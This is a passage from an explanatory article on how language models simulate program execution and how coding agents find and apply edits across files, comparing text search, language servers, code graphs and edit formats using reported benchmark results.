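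The projects are public, so the models may have seen the tests and their expected values during training. To check this, the researchers had a language model change each test's input values, leaving the project's code unchanged, then ran the new tests and recorded the results. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 69.1% to 65.0%, GPT-4.1 mini fell from 66.6% to 58.8%, and the other five models also did worse. Wang and colleagues see this as evidence of memorisation. But the model that rewrote the tests was told to make them more complex and consider edge cases, so some of the new questions may have been harder. With files from the text search, DeepSeek-R1 dropped only 1.3 points.

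The researchers also asked models to list, in order, the files a test runs through, and recorded the correct chain during a real run. Even when the prompt contained only files from the chain, Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning mode off scored highest, with 21.3% of chains exactly right. In the same setting, 95.2% of the files that DeepSeek-R1 named were correct, but it named only 35.7% of the files in the chain. If the whole chain fitted into the prompt, a model could have found every file by listing all the files it saw. The models usually named the files that the test imported directly and missed those further along the chain.

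For a refactoring, omitting a relevant file matters more than listing a few irrelevant ones, because a developer can quickly dismiss an irrelevant file but may never look at a missing one. A language server can reliably follow calls from file to file, although it may also list paths that a given test never takes.

### Newer models and longer runs

All the models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (October 2026) reports scores for newer ones. Its 400 cases come from 371 Python and C++ programs, mostly solutions to programming contests. Each program is paired with one input that leads to a short run and one that leads to a long run. The models had to predict the output of both runs and the values of several variables at two points in the long run, once inside a loop and once just after it.

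One of the programs counts certain substrings in a string of zeros and ones. For the five-character string `00110` it returns 9, which a person could work out on paper. For the long version, which has 1,002 characters, it returns 251,502.

The models had no tools. The table shows the share of correct answers in October 2026.

| Model and setting | Short run, output | Long run, output | Values inside loop | Values after loop |
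|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning | 93.0% | 77.0% | 65.5% | 63.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high reasoning | 91.5% | 71.0% | 52.8% | 39.8% |
| GLM-5.3, high reasoning | 87.2% | 64.5% | 36.2% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, reasoning off or minimal | 46.2% | 32.9% | 7.8% | 12.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, reasoning off | 19.2% | 14.5% | 0.2% | 0.5% |

Without reasoning, even GPT-5.6 Sol got fewer than half of the short runs right. Liu and colleagues found an average difference of only about five points between stronger and weaker versions. Different prompts probably explain part of this. Liu and colleagues told every model to execute the program step by step and showed it an example, whereas the October benchmark asked for the answer in a fixed format that left no room for intermediate steps.

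In 2,397 pairs of Python runs, models answered correctly on the shorter input but wrongly on the longer one 528 times, and the reverse happened 147 times. The longer inputs also led to different branches and larger numbers, so run length may not be the only cause of the additional errors. Each model answered each question once, and some of the contest problems may have been in its training data.

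The models did far worse on library code. Thirty cases used the same routine from NetworkX, a Python library for graphs, with different inputs. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 6 of the 120 questions about the routine correctly, and the other models got none right. One routine can't represent all library code, but a refactoring in a real project is more likely to involve code like this than code like a contest solution.

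### When the names change

Renaming every variable in a function consistently doesn't change what the program does, and a language server still finds the same references. A model's answer can change, however, so researchers can use renaming to test how much the model relies on names.

In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (April 2026), Spiess, Devanbu and Barr altered CRUXEval in several ways. They replaced the variable names with common names from unrelated Python projects. In a separate test, they rewrote the code without changing its behaviour, for example by turning `for` loops into `while` loops or adding lines that never run. They also changed the inputs while keeping the code the same.

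| Model | Original | New names | Rewritten code | New inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.2% | 75.8% | 76.4% | 79.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.2% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 99.4% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 97.2% | 93.9% | 87.9% | 96.6% |

The scores for new inputs come from 684 of the 800 programs. The models' original scores on those 684 were almost the same as in the table. Gemini 3 Pro got all the inputs right for 97.2% of the 684 programs, and GPT-5.2 did so for 56.1%.

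When Spiess and colleagues added a few lines to the prompt with instructions to consider types and errors, GPT-5.2's score on the unchanged programs and inputs fell from 99.1% to 76.2%, about as much as it fell with the new names. This complicates the explanation that GPT-5.2 relied on having seen the benchmark before. The researchers also used each model's default settings, so the models may have spent different amounts of reasoning on a question. Still, the study shows that some models, but not all, can lose a near-perfect score on CRUXEval after changes that should make no difference.

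In an earlier paper, *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) also found that removing meaningful names made output prediction less accurate. Accuracy fell from 85.7% to 76.1% on ClassEval, a benchmark of Python classes, and from 85.4% to 71.2% on contest programs. They argue that names help models retrieve memorised code. Another possible explanation is that names carry useful information. A reader can tell from `stubs_per_candle` what the number is for, and a model that uses this information may make fewer mistakes without having memorised the code.

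Misleading names are a better test, because a model that follows them must be ignoring what the code does. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, gave several small models 20 short functions. A 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 63.8% on the original code, 64.2% with meaningless names and 51.8% with misleading ones. In an earlier study with the same functions, 50 computer science students scored 40.5% on the original code and 38.0% with misleading names. The most experienced students did better with misleading names than with the originals, but that may be chance, given so few functions and people.

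When names in code are misleading, models' errors tend to match what the names suggest. In *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026), Shen, Xi and colleagues put names from one function into another, and the models' answers often shifted towards the function the names came from. Different prompts and further training did not remove the effect, although it was smaller when the answer was visible in nearby code. The large models in this study were older ones, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, but *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026), a case study of Claude Opus 4.6, found a similar problem. When the model reconstructed deliberately obscured code, it kept names that were plausible but wrong.

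Old codebases often contain names and comments that no longer match the code. If someone had removed the tax from `Invoice.total()` but left the comment "total() includes sales tax", a model could easily say that the total includes tax. An IDE's rename command would be unaffected, since it doesn't depend on what the method is supposed to do.

### Looking for program state inside the model

When a model gives a wrong answer, it may have lost track of a value, or it may have had the value and failed to use it. To find out which, researchers examine activations, the numbers a model computes internally while it processes text. They train a probe, a small classifier that receives only the activations and predicts a fact about the program, such as the length of `a` after line 3. If the probe predicts accurately on new programs, the activations contain information about that fact.

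*How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025) used probes to read variables' values from a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The best probe recovered 30.9% of the values, and the complete program state in 8.9% of cases. The researchers could still trace how information about particular variables moved through the network by copying activations between runs. They concluded that the network tracks the variables it needs for the answer instead of keeping a full table of values.

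A model sometimes appears to have the right value but give the wrong one. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tested six models on Python programs. When a model gave the wrong value for a variable, a probe found the right one 5.8 to 9.3 times as often as random guessing among the values in the program. But the probe never did better than the model's own output scores, which the model uses to choose its next token. The value the probe found was often the model's second choice.

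In *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026) tested whether five open models with 2 to 12 billion parameters represent something more abstract, the role a variable plays, such as counter, running sum or best value so far. Their probes could usually tell a variable with a given role from a similar one without it. Giving the variables neutral new names reduced the probes' accuracy only slightly, which suggests that the models' activations reflect more than names.

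The researchers then edited programs so that a variable lost its role, as it would if `best = max(best, x)` became `best = x`. In 81% to 88% of the pairs, the probes gave the original a higher score than the edited version, but they still classified 68% to 71% of the edited variables as having the old role. When Vasson and colleagues changed the activations to make a model write code that used a variable in a certain role, the resulting programs often failed their tests.

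*From Brewing to Resolution* (2026) sets out two general objections to probes. The first is that a probe might learn to solve the task itself from raw information in the activations, so its success would reveal little about the model. Researchers can check for this by training the same probe on arbitrary labels and seeing whether it does just as well. The second objection is that the model may not use the information a probe finds. Copying activations between runs addresses this better, because it tests whether a change inside the model affects the output.

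### Running the code instead

A coding agent can run the four-line program and read the output instead of predicting it. It can also add a print statement inside a loop to see the intermediate values that GPT-5.6 Sol got wrong more than a third of the time. For a given input in a working environment, running the code removes almost all of the weakness that these benchmarks measure, since their correct answers also come from running the code.

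Spiess and colleagues included inputs that make a program stop with an error. GPT-5.2 predicted the right error for only 14.8% of them, but for 80.6% when the prompt mentioned errors. An agent that runs the program sees the error even if nobody told it to expect one.

Simulating code better may therefore matter less for an agent. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* cites a 2025 experiment in which Meta trained an 8-billion-parameter model on records of running Python programs. Its accuracy at predicting outputs on CRUXEval rose from 44.6% to 73.9%. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix real bugs and can run code, it scored 18.4%, compared with 18.6% without this training. This is one small model that scored low on bug fixing, so a stronger model might benefit more.

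However, running the code is not always possible. Wang and colleagues used a GPT-4-based tool to install 100 Python projects and run their tests. Only 15 projects passed all their tests and produced usable records. The tool was limited to 15 steps per project, and a current agent with more time would probably get further. Other programs need a database, a licence or special hardware, or perform actions that shouldn't be repeated for a test, such as charging a customer's card.

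A run also shows only what the code does with the input it was given. If the third line of the example is `if vip: b.append(2)`, a run with an ordinary customer prints 1 and never runs the append. To find an input that reaches a particular line, a model has to reason backwards from the code. Liu and colleagues found that on complex problems, models were worse at predicting inputs than outputs. An agent can compensate by trying many inputs if it knows which case it is looking for.

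An agent also has to recognise that there is something to check. If it believes the comment above `total()`, it has no obvious reason to run the method and compare the result. In the billing project, if no test opens the page, all the tests can pass after the rename even though the HTML template still contains the old name.

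## How agents find the places an edit must touch

An agent can fix the HTML template in the billing project only if it finds the template. Researchers use the term localization for finding the files and functions that must change to fulfill a request. In a rename, the agent starts with a known method and has to find everything that depends on it. If a bug report names no code, the agent has to locate the fault from a description of what went wrong.

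### The search loop

Suppose an accountant reports that discounts should apply to the price before tax, but customers are getting them on the tax as well. An agent with text search might proceed like this:

1. It searches for `discount` and gets a few lines from `Checkout.java`, along with an advertisement in a newsletter.
2. It opens `Checkout.java`. The arithmetic in `applyDiscount` is correct, but the amount passed to it comes from `invoice.total()`.
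3. The model now suspects the amount rather than the percentage. It searches for `total` and gets the 14 lines from the rename example, four of which concern carts.
4. It opens `Invoice.java` and reads that `total()` returns `net() + tax()`. The discount therefore reduces the tax too.
5. It searches for `applyDiscount` to see which other code relies on it before choosing where to make the fix.

The first search, for "discount", could not have found `Invoice.java` because the word doesn't occur in that file. The model found the file by reading one result, revising its guess and searching again.

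Each result also affects the next search. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?* that repeated runs on the same bug can visit different files and produce different patches, even when the runs all succeed or all fail.

### What a server or a graph adds

With a language server, the agent could replace the third step with a "go to definition" request for `total` in the line `invoice.total()`. The server would return the position in `Invoice.java` and leave out the carts. In the fifth step, a "find references" request would list the uses of `applyDiscount`. Neither request can replace the first step, because both need a position in a file and the accountant's report doesn't contain one. Many servers can also search for a symbol by name, but the accountant didn't give a name either.

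Line and character positions are awkward for a model to use. An edit higher up in a file can make old line numbers wrong. The Language Server Protocol also counts characters in UTF-16 by default, while many other tools use UTF-8, so an accented letter earlier in a line can shift the position. Zhang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Compiler and Language Server Feedback*, describes Lanser-CLI, a command-line tool that lets an agent write `py://pkg.mod#Class.method:body` instead of a position. The tool finds the matching position and scores the candidates if there are several. Before an edit, it asks for confirmation unless the best candidate scores high enough and is clearly ahead of the next.

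A code graph is a map of the project that a program computes in advance. It adds other relationships to the call graph. In *LARGER* (Hu, Su and colleagues, 2026), the nodes are directories, files, classes and functions, and the edges record which node contains, imports or calls another. Some edges link code to its tests or documentation. An agent that asked for everything within two steps of `amountToCharge` would get `total()`, `net()` and `tax()` in one query. Without a special rule, the graph would miss the HTML template, as an IDE would.

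Another method searches by meaning. A small model converts each piece of code into a vector, a list of numbers, so that pieces with similar meanings get similar vectors. The accountant's sentence could then match `applyDiscount` even if they share no words. The search tool in *Small Agents with Semantic Search* (2026) combines this with text search. An optional text pattern first selects the candidates, then a 17-million-parameter model ranks them by how well they fit a description.

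### How researchers score localization

Many of the studies use SWE-bench, a collection of real GitHub issues from open-source Python projects, or one of its successors. Each task gives the agent an issue and the code as it was before the fix. The files and functions that the human developer changed count as the correct locations to edit.

Lin and colleagues score an agent's ranked list with File@k and Func@k, the share of tasks for which the first *k* files or functions on the list include all of the right ones. *Code Isn't Memory* (Bhola, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) uses a more lenient measure, acc@k, which counts a task as a success if at least one right file is among the first *k* that the agent reached.

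Suppose the accountant's bug requires changes to two functions in different files, and an agent's first five answers include only one of them. The task fails under Func@5 but passes under acc@5, and recall for that task is 0.5.

The stricter measure is more useful for changes that touch many files, but SWE-bench has few such changes. Lin and colleagues used 274 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a smaller selection of SWE-bench tasks. Each of the 274 has a single right file, and 84.0% have a single right function. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that engineers screened for quality, 85.8% have one right file. These scores therefore mostly measure how well agents find the source of a bug, and are weaker evidence of how well they find every place that a rename affects.

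SWE-bench scores also need care because the tests can reject correct solutions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting Verified scores in February 2026. OpenAI's engineers audited 138 Verified tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently, and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. One task asked for type hints in diagrams, but its hidden tests imported a function named `get_annotation`. That name wasn't in the description, so a correct solution that used another name would have failed.

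Models had also memorised some of the fixes. Given only a short description of an issue in Astropy, an astronomy library, Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and method that the fix had changed and quoted a comment from the code. Memorisation can raise localization scores because the model doesn't need to search. It can also hide differences between search tools, because an agent will do well on a memorised task with any of them.

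OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew that advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the Pro tasks are broken too. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that every leaderboard should publish its audit results, its checks for leaked answers, and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. Faulty tests affect the share of tasks that an agent solves, but not File@k, which compares an agent's answers with the human fix.

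### When one search has to find everything

An agent wouldn't need the loop if a single search could go straight from the accountant's sentence to the right code. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how close current models come to this with *CORE-Bench*, a benchmark of over 180,000 queries. Most are traditional code search, such as finding a function that matches a description, but 5,061 are requests from 632 repositories, for which a model has to find the code that the developers changed.

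The researchers tested models that search by meaning, giving each one attempt per query. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, one of the strongest, scored 71.7 out of 100 on traditional code search but 20.3 on finding the code to change. The score, NDCG@10, is higher when right answers appear nearer the top of the first ten results. Even the first 100 results contained only 48.0% of the right pieces of code.

This is hard partly because a request describes a problem while the code describes a solution, and because large projects contain many similar-looking functions. Each request in this part of the benchmark also has about ten correct pieces of code to find, on average. Further training on real code changes from other projects raised the score from 20.3 to 32.8, but lowered the score on traditional search from 71.7 to 63.0.

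When the researchers shortened the requests to resemble what people type to a coding assistant, the untrained model's score fell from 20.3 to 17.2. The shorter versions sometimes left out error messages or names that could have matched the code, which is a reason for developers to paste the full error text into a request.

An agent may also need to read more code than it changes. One request in Django, a Python web framework, led to a change in one piece of code, but the researchers identified 58 pieces as useful background. They based these labels on files an agent had opened during the task. The model behind the agent then voted twice on whether each piece was relevant, and a different model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, voted once. Only 3.7% of the requests to change code were refactorings, so the benchmark provides little evidence about refactoring.

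### Text search against code graphs

Lin and colleagues compared the search loop with a graph-based agent before testing their own method. They ran both agents on the 274 SWE-bench Lite tasks with the same model and limits.

| Agent | Main search method | File@1 | File@5 | Func@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | text search | 91.2% | 96.7% | 83.2% |
| LocAgent | code graph | 72.6% | 86.1% | 59.5% |

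LocAgent scored 23.7 points lower than the text-search agent on Func@5, even though its graph should have made calls easier to follow. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the graph, because the two agents also differ in their instructions and tools. Lin and colleagues used GPT-5.1-codex, which may have favoured the text-search agent because OpenAI built the model for Codex.

A graph-based method can also rank a useful definition too low. *Better Call Grep* (2026) describes a developer who is about to call `draw()` on a deck of cards in a poker program. A graph-based method ranked the definition of the `Deck` class ninth and returned only part of it. A text search for "Deck" found the definition and the code that creates a deck.

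Lin and colleagues then put structural information where a text search would find it. Their system, CodeAnchor, analyses a project in advance and adds comments to the source files. In the billing project, a comment in their format would look like this:

```java
// === Function Annotation ===
// function applyDiscount
// used by: amountToCharge
// === Function Annotation ===
private long applyDiscount(long owed, long percentOff) {
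```

The agent needs no new tool because it reads the comments along with the code, and a search for `amountToCharge` also finds this line. The current version works only for Python. The analysis took 133 seconds for Django, which has 367,000 lines.

The researchers ran Codex on the original code and on three tagged versions. The table shows Func@5 for both benchmarks, and the average number of tool calls and input tokens on SWE-bench Lite.

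| Comments in the code | Func@5, Lite | Func@5, Verified | Tool calls, Lite | Input tokens, Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.2% | 61.9% | 35.3 | 406,000 |
| Calls, imports and inheritance, in both directions | 85.4% | 63.1% | 33.7 | 446,000 |
| The same, plus settings and data flow | 85.4% | 62.9% | 38.6 | 530,000 |
| Backward links only, such as callers | 82.4% | 63.3% | 55.0 | 566,000 |

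The simplest tags raised accuracy on Lite by 2.2 points (six of 274 tasks) and used about 10% more input tokens. Tags for settings and data flow used more tokens without improving accuracy on Lite.

Linking only to callers worked badly on Lite, but it did slightly better than the other versions on Verified, which has larger projects. In a large project, hundreds of functions may call the same helper. If each has a comment naming the helper, a search for that name returns hundreds of extra lines. Linking only to callers avoids most of this repetition.

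The tags also made overall results more consistent between runs. The researchers ran Codex ten times on 50 Lite tasks, with and without the simplest tags. With the tags, the standard deviation of Func@5 between runs fell from 4.3 to 2.2 points, and the average rose from 74.0% to 77.2%. But the researchers had favored tasks on which the tagged and untagged versions had disagreed, so the difference may be smaller on ordinary tasks. Outcomes on individual tasks varied almost as much with the tags as without them.

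In one Django bug, an error in a web address produced a server failure instead of a "page not found" message. Without tags, the agent searched for "resolve", got 83 matches and ended up in the wrong file. With tags, it found that `response_for_exception` used a function it had already located, and went directly to the right place. However, the tagged run used twice as many input tokens because it explored more of the code.

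Better localization can lead to better fixes. On 80 SWE-bench Verified tasks where the two versions listed different functions, the researchers gave each list to the same repair agent. It solved 48 tasks with the list from the tagged code and 38 with the other. They estimate a gain of about two percentage points over all 500 tasks.

Hu and colleagues' tool, LARGER, also adds structure to ordinary search results, but without changing the files. It matches each line that a text search returns to a node in a graph, then adds that node's most relevant neighbours, leaving out those whose links are too uncertain. With fixed settings, LARGER's file-level Acc@5 on the LocBench benchmark was 11.8 points higher than that of the strongest other method.

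An agent that searches with tags provably sees at least as many of the right places as one with plain text search, if both send the same queries. Real agents, however, change their searches according to what they read. In the CodeAnchor experiment, the tags sometimes sent the agent to a related function first, and File@1 on Lite fell from 91.2% to 89.8%.

Bhola and colleagues tested a larger change, an index that combines text search, search by meaning and a call graph. The index is part of SuperCoder, an agent made by their employer, SuperAGI. They ran SuperCoder with and without the index on 91 tasks in Go, Java and Python, three times each, with Claude Opus 4.7 as the model. They also ran OpenCode, an agent that relies on text search.

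| Agent | Right file among the first five reached | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| SuperCoder with the index | 84.5% | 50.4% |
| SuperCoder without the index | 44.3% | 41.9% |
| OpenCode | 75.3% | 45.3% |

The index made SuperCoder much better at finding files, but without an index, OpenCode did far better than SuperCoder. Much of the gain seems to come from making up for SuperCoder's weak use of text search. SuperCoder with the index still did better than OpenCode, but the difference could be chance (p = 0.08 for finding files and 0.087 for solving tasks). It did cost less, at $2.30 per solved task compared with OpenCode's $2.92.

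### Text search against a language server

In *Does a Language Server Save Tokens for Coding Agents?*, Xu (2026) found hardly any measurements to support what vendors often claim, that language servers save tokens by returning fewer irrelevant lines. Xu also ran a small study in which all the agents could read and edit files but had different search tools.

| Version | Search tools |
|---|---|
| Text search only | grep |
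| Server only | references, definitions and file outlines |
| Free choice | both |
| Server first | both, with an instruction to use the server first |
| Server with source lines | references with two lines of code on either side (renames only) |

Xu measured tokens to success, the average number of tokens used in successful runs. Because this leaves out failed runs, Xu reports success rates next to the token counts. If an agent uses 1,000 tokens on each of ten runs and five succeed, tokens to success is 1,000. Bhola and colleagues' cost per solved task would divide the tokens from all ten runs by the five successes, giving 2,000.

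In the first experiment, the agent had to name the files to change for six SWE-bench Lite issues from requests, a Python library for web traffic. Xu ran each version three times per issue.

| Model | Text search only | Server only | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 920 tokens | 971 tokens | +6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 606 tokens | 1,319 tokens | +118% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11,911 tokens | 8,799 tokens | −26% |

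Only Haiku, the weakest of the three models, used fewer tokens with the server. The issues usually named the relevant function, so one text search was often enough. When the models were free to choose, Opus never used the server, and the other two used it for 4% and 6% of their searches. When Xu told Opus to use the server first, it still made 51 text searches and only 4 server requests, and its success rate fell from 100% to 89%.

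Lin and colleagues had seen the same habit in a pilot with 20 tasks, where Codex mostly searched by text even though it had an optional call-graph tool. Xu suspects that models rely on grep because their training data contains many examples of people using it and very few of programs querying a language server.

### Finding every call

The server did better when the task was to list every call to a given function. Xu tested five functions from requests, with three runs of each version, and compared the answers with the references found by Pyright, a type checker and language server for Python. These are the results for Opus 4.8:

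| Version | Precision | Recall | Mean F1 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text search only | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.706 | 1,136 |
| Server only | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.778 | 1,347 |
| Free choice | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.706 | 1,354 |
| Server first | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.710 | 1,499 |

Every place the agent listed using the language server was right, but about a quarter of those it listed using text search were wrong, because it included comments, strings or unrelated functions with the same name. The agent used more tokens with the server because the server returned only file names and line numbers. The agent had to open the files to see the calls, whereas grep prints each matching line.

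Recall was about two-thirds in every version. Xu concludes that the agents weren't thorough enough, but Pyright's references may include lines that import a function without calling it, in which case an agent that correctly listed only the calls would lose recall. Opus, Sonnet and Haiku also got exactly the same F1 with text search, 0.706, which would be a strange coincidence if the score depended on how carefully each model worked.

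On this task, the models used the language server for 45% to 57% of their searches when they could choose between it and text search. They seem to have chosen it because it suits requests to find every caller, but Opus was no more accurate with both tools than with text search alone.

How much a language server helps depends on how distinctive the function names are. Xu repeated the test on two TypeScript projects. In remeda, a library with distinctive function names, text search had a precision of 1.00 and the server didn't improve F1. In hono, a web framework with names such as `html` and `stream`, text search had a precision of 0.51, and the server raised F1 by 0.245 and cut token use by 12%.

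The same pattern appeared within hono:

| Function | Gain in F1 from the server | Precision with text search |
|---|---|---|
| `parseAccept` | +0.550 | 0.07 |
| `html` | +0.265 | 0.18 |
| `stream` | +0.428 | 0.25 |
| `getRuntimeKey` | +0.150 | 0.71 |
| `escapeToBuffer` | +0.080 | 0.84 |
| `decodeBase64` | none | 1.00 |

In the billing project, `total` is an ambiguous name, while `applyDiscount` is probably unique. An agent could run one text search first and query the language server only if the search returns many unrelated lines.

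### Renaming across files

Xu also had the agents make edits. On six single-file bug fixes from requests, agents with text search alone solved 83%, those free to choose between text search and the language server solved 58%, and those told to use the server first solved 75%. All the failures were wrong or missing edits. None came from overlooking a place in the code, but each fix involved only one file.

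The second set of edits was six renames of helper functions, each used in two to six files, with two or three runs of each rename. All the agents made the edits themselves, without access to the server's rename command.

| Version | Renames that passed | Share of files fully updated |
|---|---|---|
| Text search only | 1.00 | 1.000 |
| Server, positions only | 0.67 | 0.930 |
| Server with source lines | 0.83 | 0.958 |

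When the server returned only the positions of references, agents failed a third of the renames according to Xu's results table, though the abstract gives three-quarters. They opened 15.2 files per run to look at the references. When the server also returned the surrounding lines, agents opened 3.2 files per run, used 19% fewer tokens and passed more renames.

The remaining gap comes from a single function, `default_hooks`, whose name also occurs in a comment. Pyright returned all six references in the code but not the comment, which isn't a reference. Text search found the comment. The test failed any rename that left the old name anywhere, so a stale comment counted as much as a broken call. If the test had only run the code, Pyright might have matched text search on this function.

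The renames also didn't test the main weakness of text search. The two helpers Xu names, `default_hooks` and `to_native_string`, have distinctive names, so a search for them is unlikely to return unrelated code. Renaming `Invoice.total()` would be harder, because the agent would have to leave the four `Cart` lines unchanged.

Xu had to fix two problems with the language servers to make the comparison fair. The Python server pylsp found only 5 of 15 references to `to_native_string`, while Pyright found 14. But Pyright returned only the definition if the agent queried it before it had analysed the other files. Waiting 40 seconds didn't help. Pyright returned all 14 after Xu opened every source file in the server.

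An incomplete answer like this looks just like a complete one, so an agent that trusted it would update one place and leave the other 13 unchanged. Opening the files took about 15 seconds per run in requests, which has only 19 source files. In remeda, a TypeScript server also returned only one reference to a function that 108 files use, until it finished indexing after about ten seconds. Xu reports that Serena, a toolkit that connects agents to language servers, builds its index in advance and waits for it before answering.

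The samples are so small that the gap between 1.00 and 0.83 is one rename out of six. The three Claude models had also probably seen the requests library during training. But the failures have clear mechanical causes, so the same problems are likely to occur in other projects, even if the percentages differ.

### Why SWE-Master found a gain

In *SWE-Master*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) report better results with a language server. They gave agents tools to find a symbol by name across the project, look up definitions, references and callers, and outline files. They tested these tools on SWE-bench Verified with two open models, then trained their own model, SWE-Master, to use them by showing it successful runs of stronger models.

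| Model | Solved without server | Solved with server | Turns without | Turns with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 68.4% | 70.4% | 82.0 | 77.0 |
| GLM-4.7 | 66.2% | 67.6% | 97.3 | 94.4 |
| SWE-Master | 61.4% | 61.0% | 111.2 | 91.7 |

With a language server, SWE-Master solved about as many tasks as it did without one but used 23.7% fewer input tokens. The version with the server had also received extra training, which Song and colleagues acknowledge accounts for part of the reduction. They did not test a version with the same training but no server, so it is unclear how much. The two open models gained 2.0 and 1.4 points, or ten and seven tasks out of 500, which could be chance.

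The disagreement with Xu is partly due to the length of the tasks. In Xu's localization test, an agent needed about 1,000 tokens to name a file that the issue text had nearly identified. SWE-Master used about 5.5 million input tokens on an average repair, so a language server had much more searching to shorten.

Song and colleagues describe a bug in xarray, a Python library for labelled data, in which a method changed the original dataset instead of a copy. The agent with the language server jumped from one definition to the next until it found a method that returned the same object it had received, which is the kind of aliasing that `b = a` creates in the four-line program. This agent solved the task in 57 steps, while an agent with text search failed after 91. The text-search agent ran in a different framework, OpenHands, so the language server may not be the only reason for the difference.

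The models also differ in strength. Xu's weakest model was the only one that saved tokens on localization, and SWE-Master, with 32 billion parameters, is much weaker than Opus. Finally, SWE-Master was trained on examples of good server use, whereas the Claude models in Xu's study received the tools without such training and often ignored them.

### Training agents to use a server's answers

As a remedy, Xu proposes training models to choose between text search and a language server. An agent called RepoNavigator is already a step in that direction. According to *CodeNib* (2026), it learns localization with a single jump-to-definition tool through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results.

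Zhang proposes using the server's answers as the reward. After each action, the method calculates

*r* = *w*<sub>D</sub>(*D*<sub>before</sub> − *D*<sub>after</sub>) + *w*<sub>S</sub>(*S*<sub>after</sub> − *S*<sub>before</sub>) + *w*<sub>A</sub>(*A*<sub>after</sub> − *A*<sub>before</sub>) − *w*<sub>E</sub>*E*.

*D* is the number of errors that the compiler or server reports, *S* measures whether an edit has passed its safety checks, and *A* is the tool's confidence that it has found the right symbol. *E* is 1 if the tool call fails and 0 otherwise. The weights *w* set how much each part counts.

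In Zhang's example, an agent renames `load_data` to `read_data`. Errors fall from 5 to 2, the safety score rises from 0 to 1, and confidence rises from 0.70 to 0.94. Weighting these improvements by 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 gives a reward of 1.5 + 0.4 + 0.024 = 1.924.

If an agent renames `Invoice.total()` by editing the declaration first, the six calls stop compiling and the formula lowers the reward by 6 × 0.5 = 3. The agent regains those 3 points as it updates the calls, so neither the temporary errors nor the order of the edits affects the total.

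Zhang gives worked examples but no training experiment, so there is no evidence yet that the reward improves an agent. The reward also depends on what the language server can detect. An agent that updates every call but misses the HTML template causes no compiler errors, so it would receive the same reward as one that finds the template.

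## How agents apply edits, from one method to many files

After an agent finds all ten places affected by the `Invoice.total()` rename, the model describes each change as text, and the agent program applies it. This text can take several forms, each prone to a different kind of error.

### Describing an edit

In one common form, the model quotes the old text and supplies the new text. For the call in `Checkout.java`, it would write something like this:

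```
file:      Checkout.java
old text:  long owed = invoice.total();
new text:  long owed = invoice.amountDue();
```

According to Anthropic's *Text editor tool*, the old text must match the file exactly, including spaces and indentation. Some tools also require the old text to occur exactly once. The documentation page *edit_file* describes this rule for spadebox, a small set of agent tools, where the model can instead set an option to replace every occurrence. Under this rule, if the model quoted only `total()` from `Invoice.java`, the edit would fail because that text occurs in both the comment and the declaration. The model would get an error message and could try again with `long total()`.

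A patch, or diff, is the format in which version-control programs show changes. It marks removed lines with a minus sign and added lines with a plus sign, and usually includes some unchanged lines around them:

```diff
@@ -41,3 +41,3 @@
     long amountToCharge(Invoice invoice, long percentOff) {
-        long owed = invoice.total();
+        long owed = invoice.amountDue();
         long due = applyDiscount(owed, percentOff);
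```

The header means this fragment covers three lines, starting at line 41, in both the old and the new file. The program that applies the patch can find where the change goes by these numbers, the unchanged lines, or both.

A model can also replace a range of lines, replace a function by name, rewrite the whole file, or run a command that replaces text throughout the repository.

| Form | How the program finds the place | Possible error in the billing project |
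|---|---|---|
| Quoted text | by the old text | `sum += item.total();` occurs twice, once for invoices and once for carts |
| Patch | by line numbers, unchanged lines or both | the model miscounts the lines or misquotes one |
| Line range | by line numbers | the agent has just added an import at the top, so the call has moved down a line |
| Function name | by the name | the same file also contains `Cart.total()` |
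| Whole file | the new text replaces everything | the model alters the tax calculation while copying it |
| Scripted replacement | by a search pattern | the pattern also matches the cart lines |

### Edits that land in the wrong place

When an edit fails with an error message, the agent has to try again. An edit that changes the wrong lines without an error is more serious, because the agent carries on as if the edit had succeeded. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) measured how often this happens with each form of edit, using 640 edits in 224 Python files with the correct results fixed in advance. Before applying the edits, Althoubi re-indented the code or added and removed lines above it, to imitate a file that changes after an agent has read it.

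| Form | Correct in the unchanged file | Correct after the file changed | Wrong without an error after the file changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted text, exact match | 100% | 17.6% | 0% |
| Quoted text, ignoring differences in spacing | 100% | 57.1% | 0% |
| Quoted text, approximate match | 100% | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Patch with unchanged lines | 100% | 37.5–53.6% | 0% |
| Line range | 100% | 0% | 99.1% |

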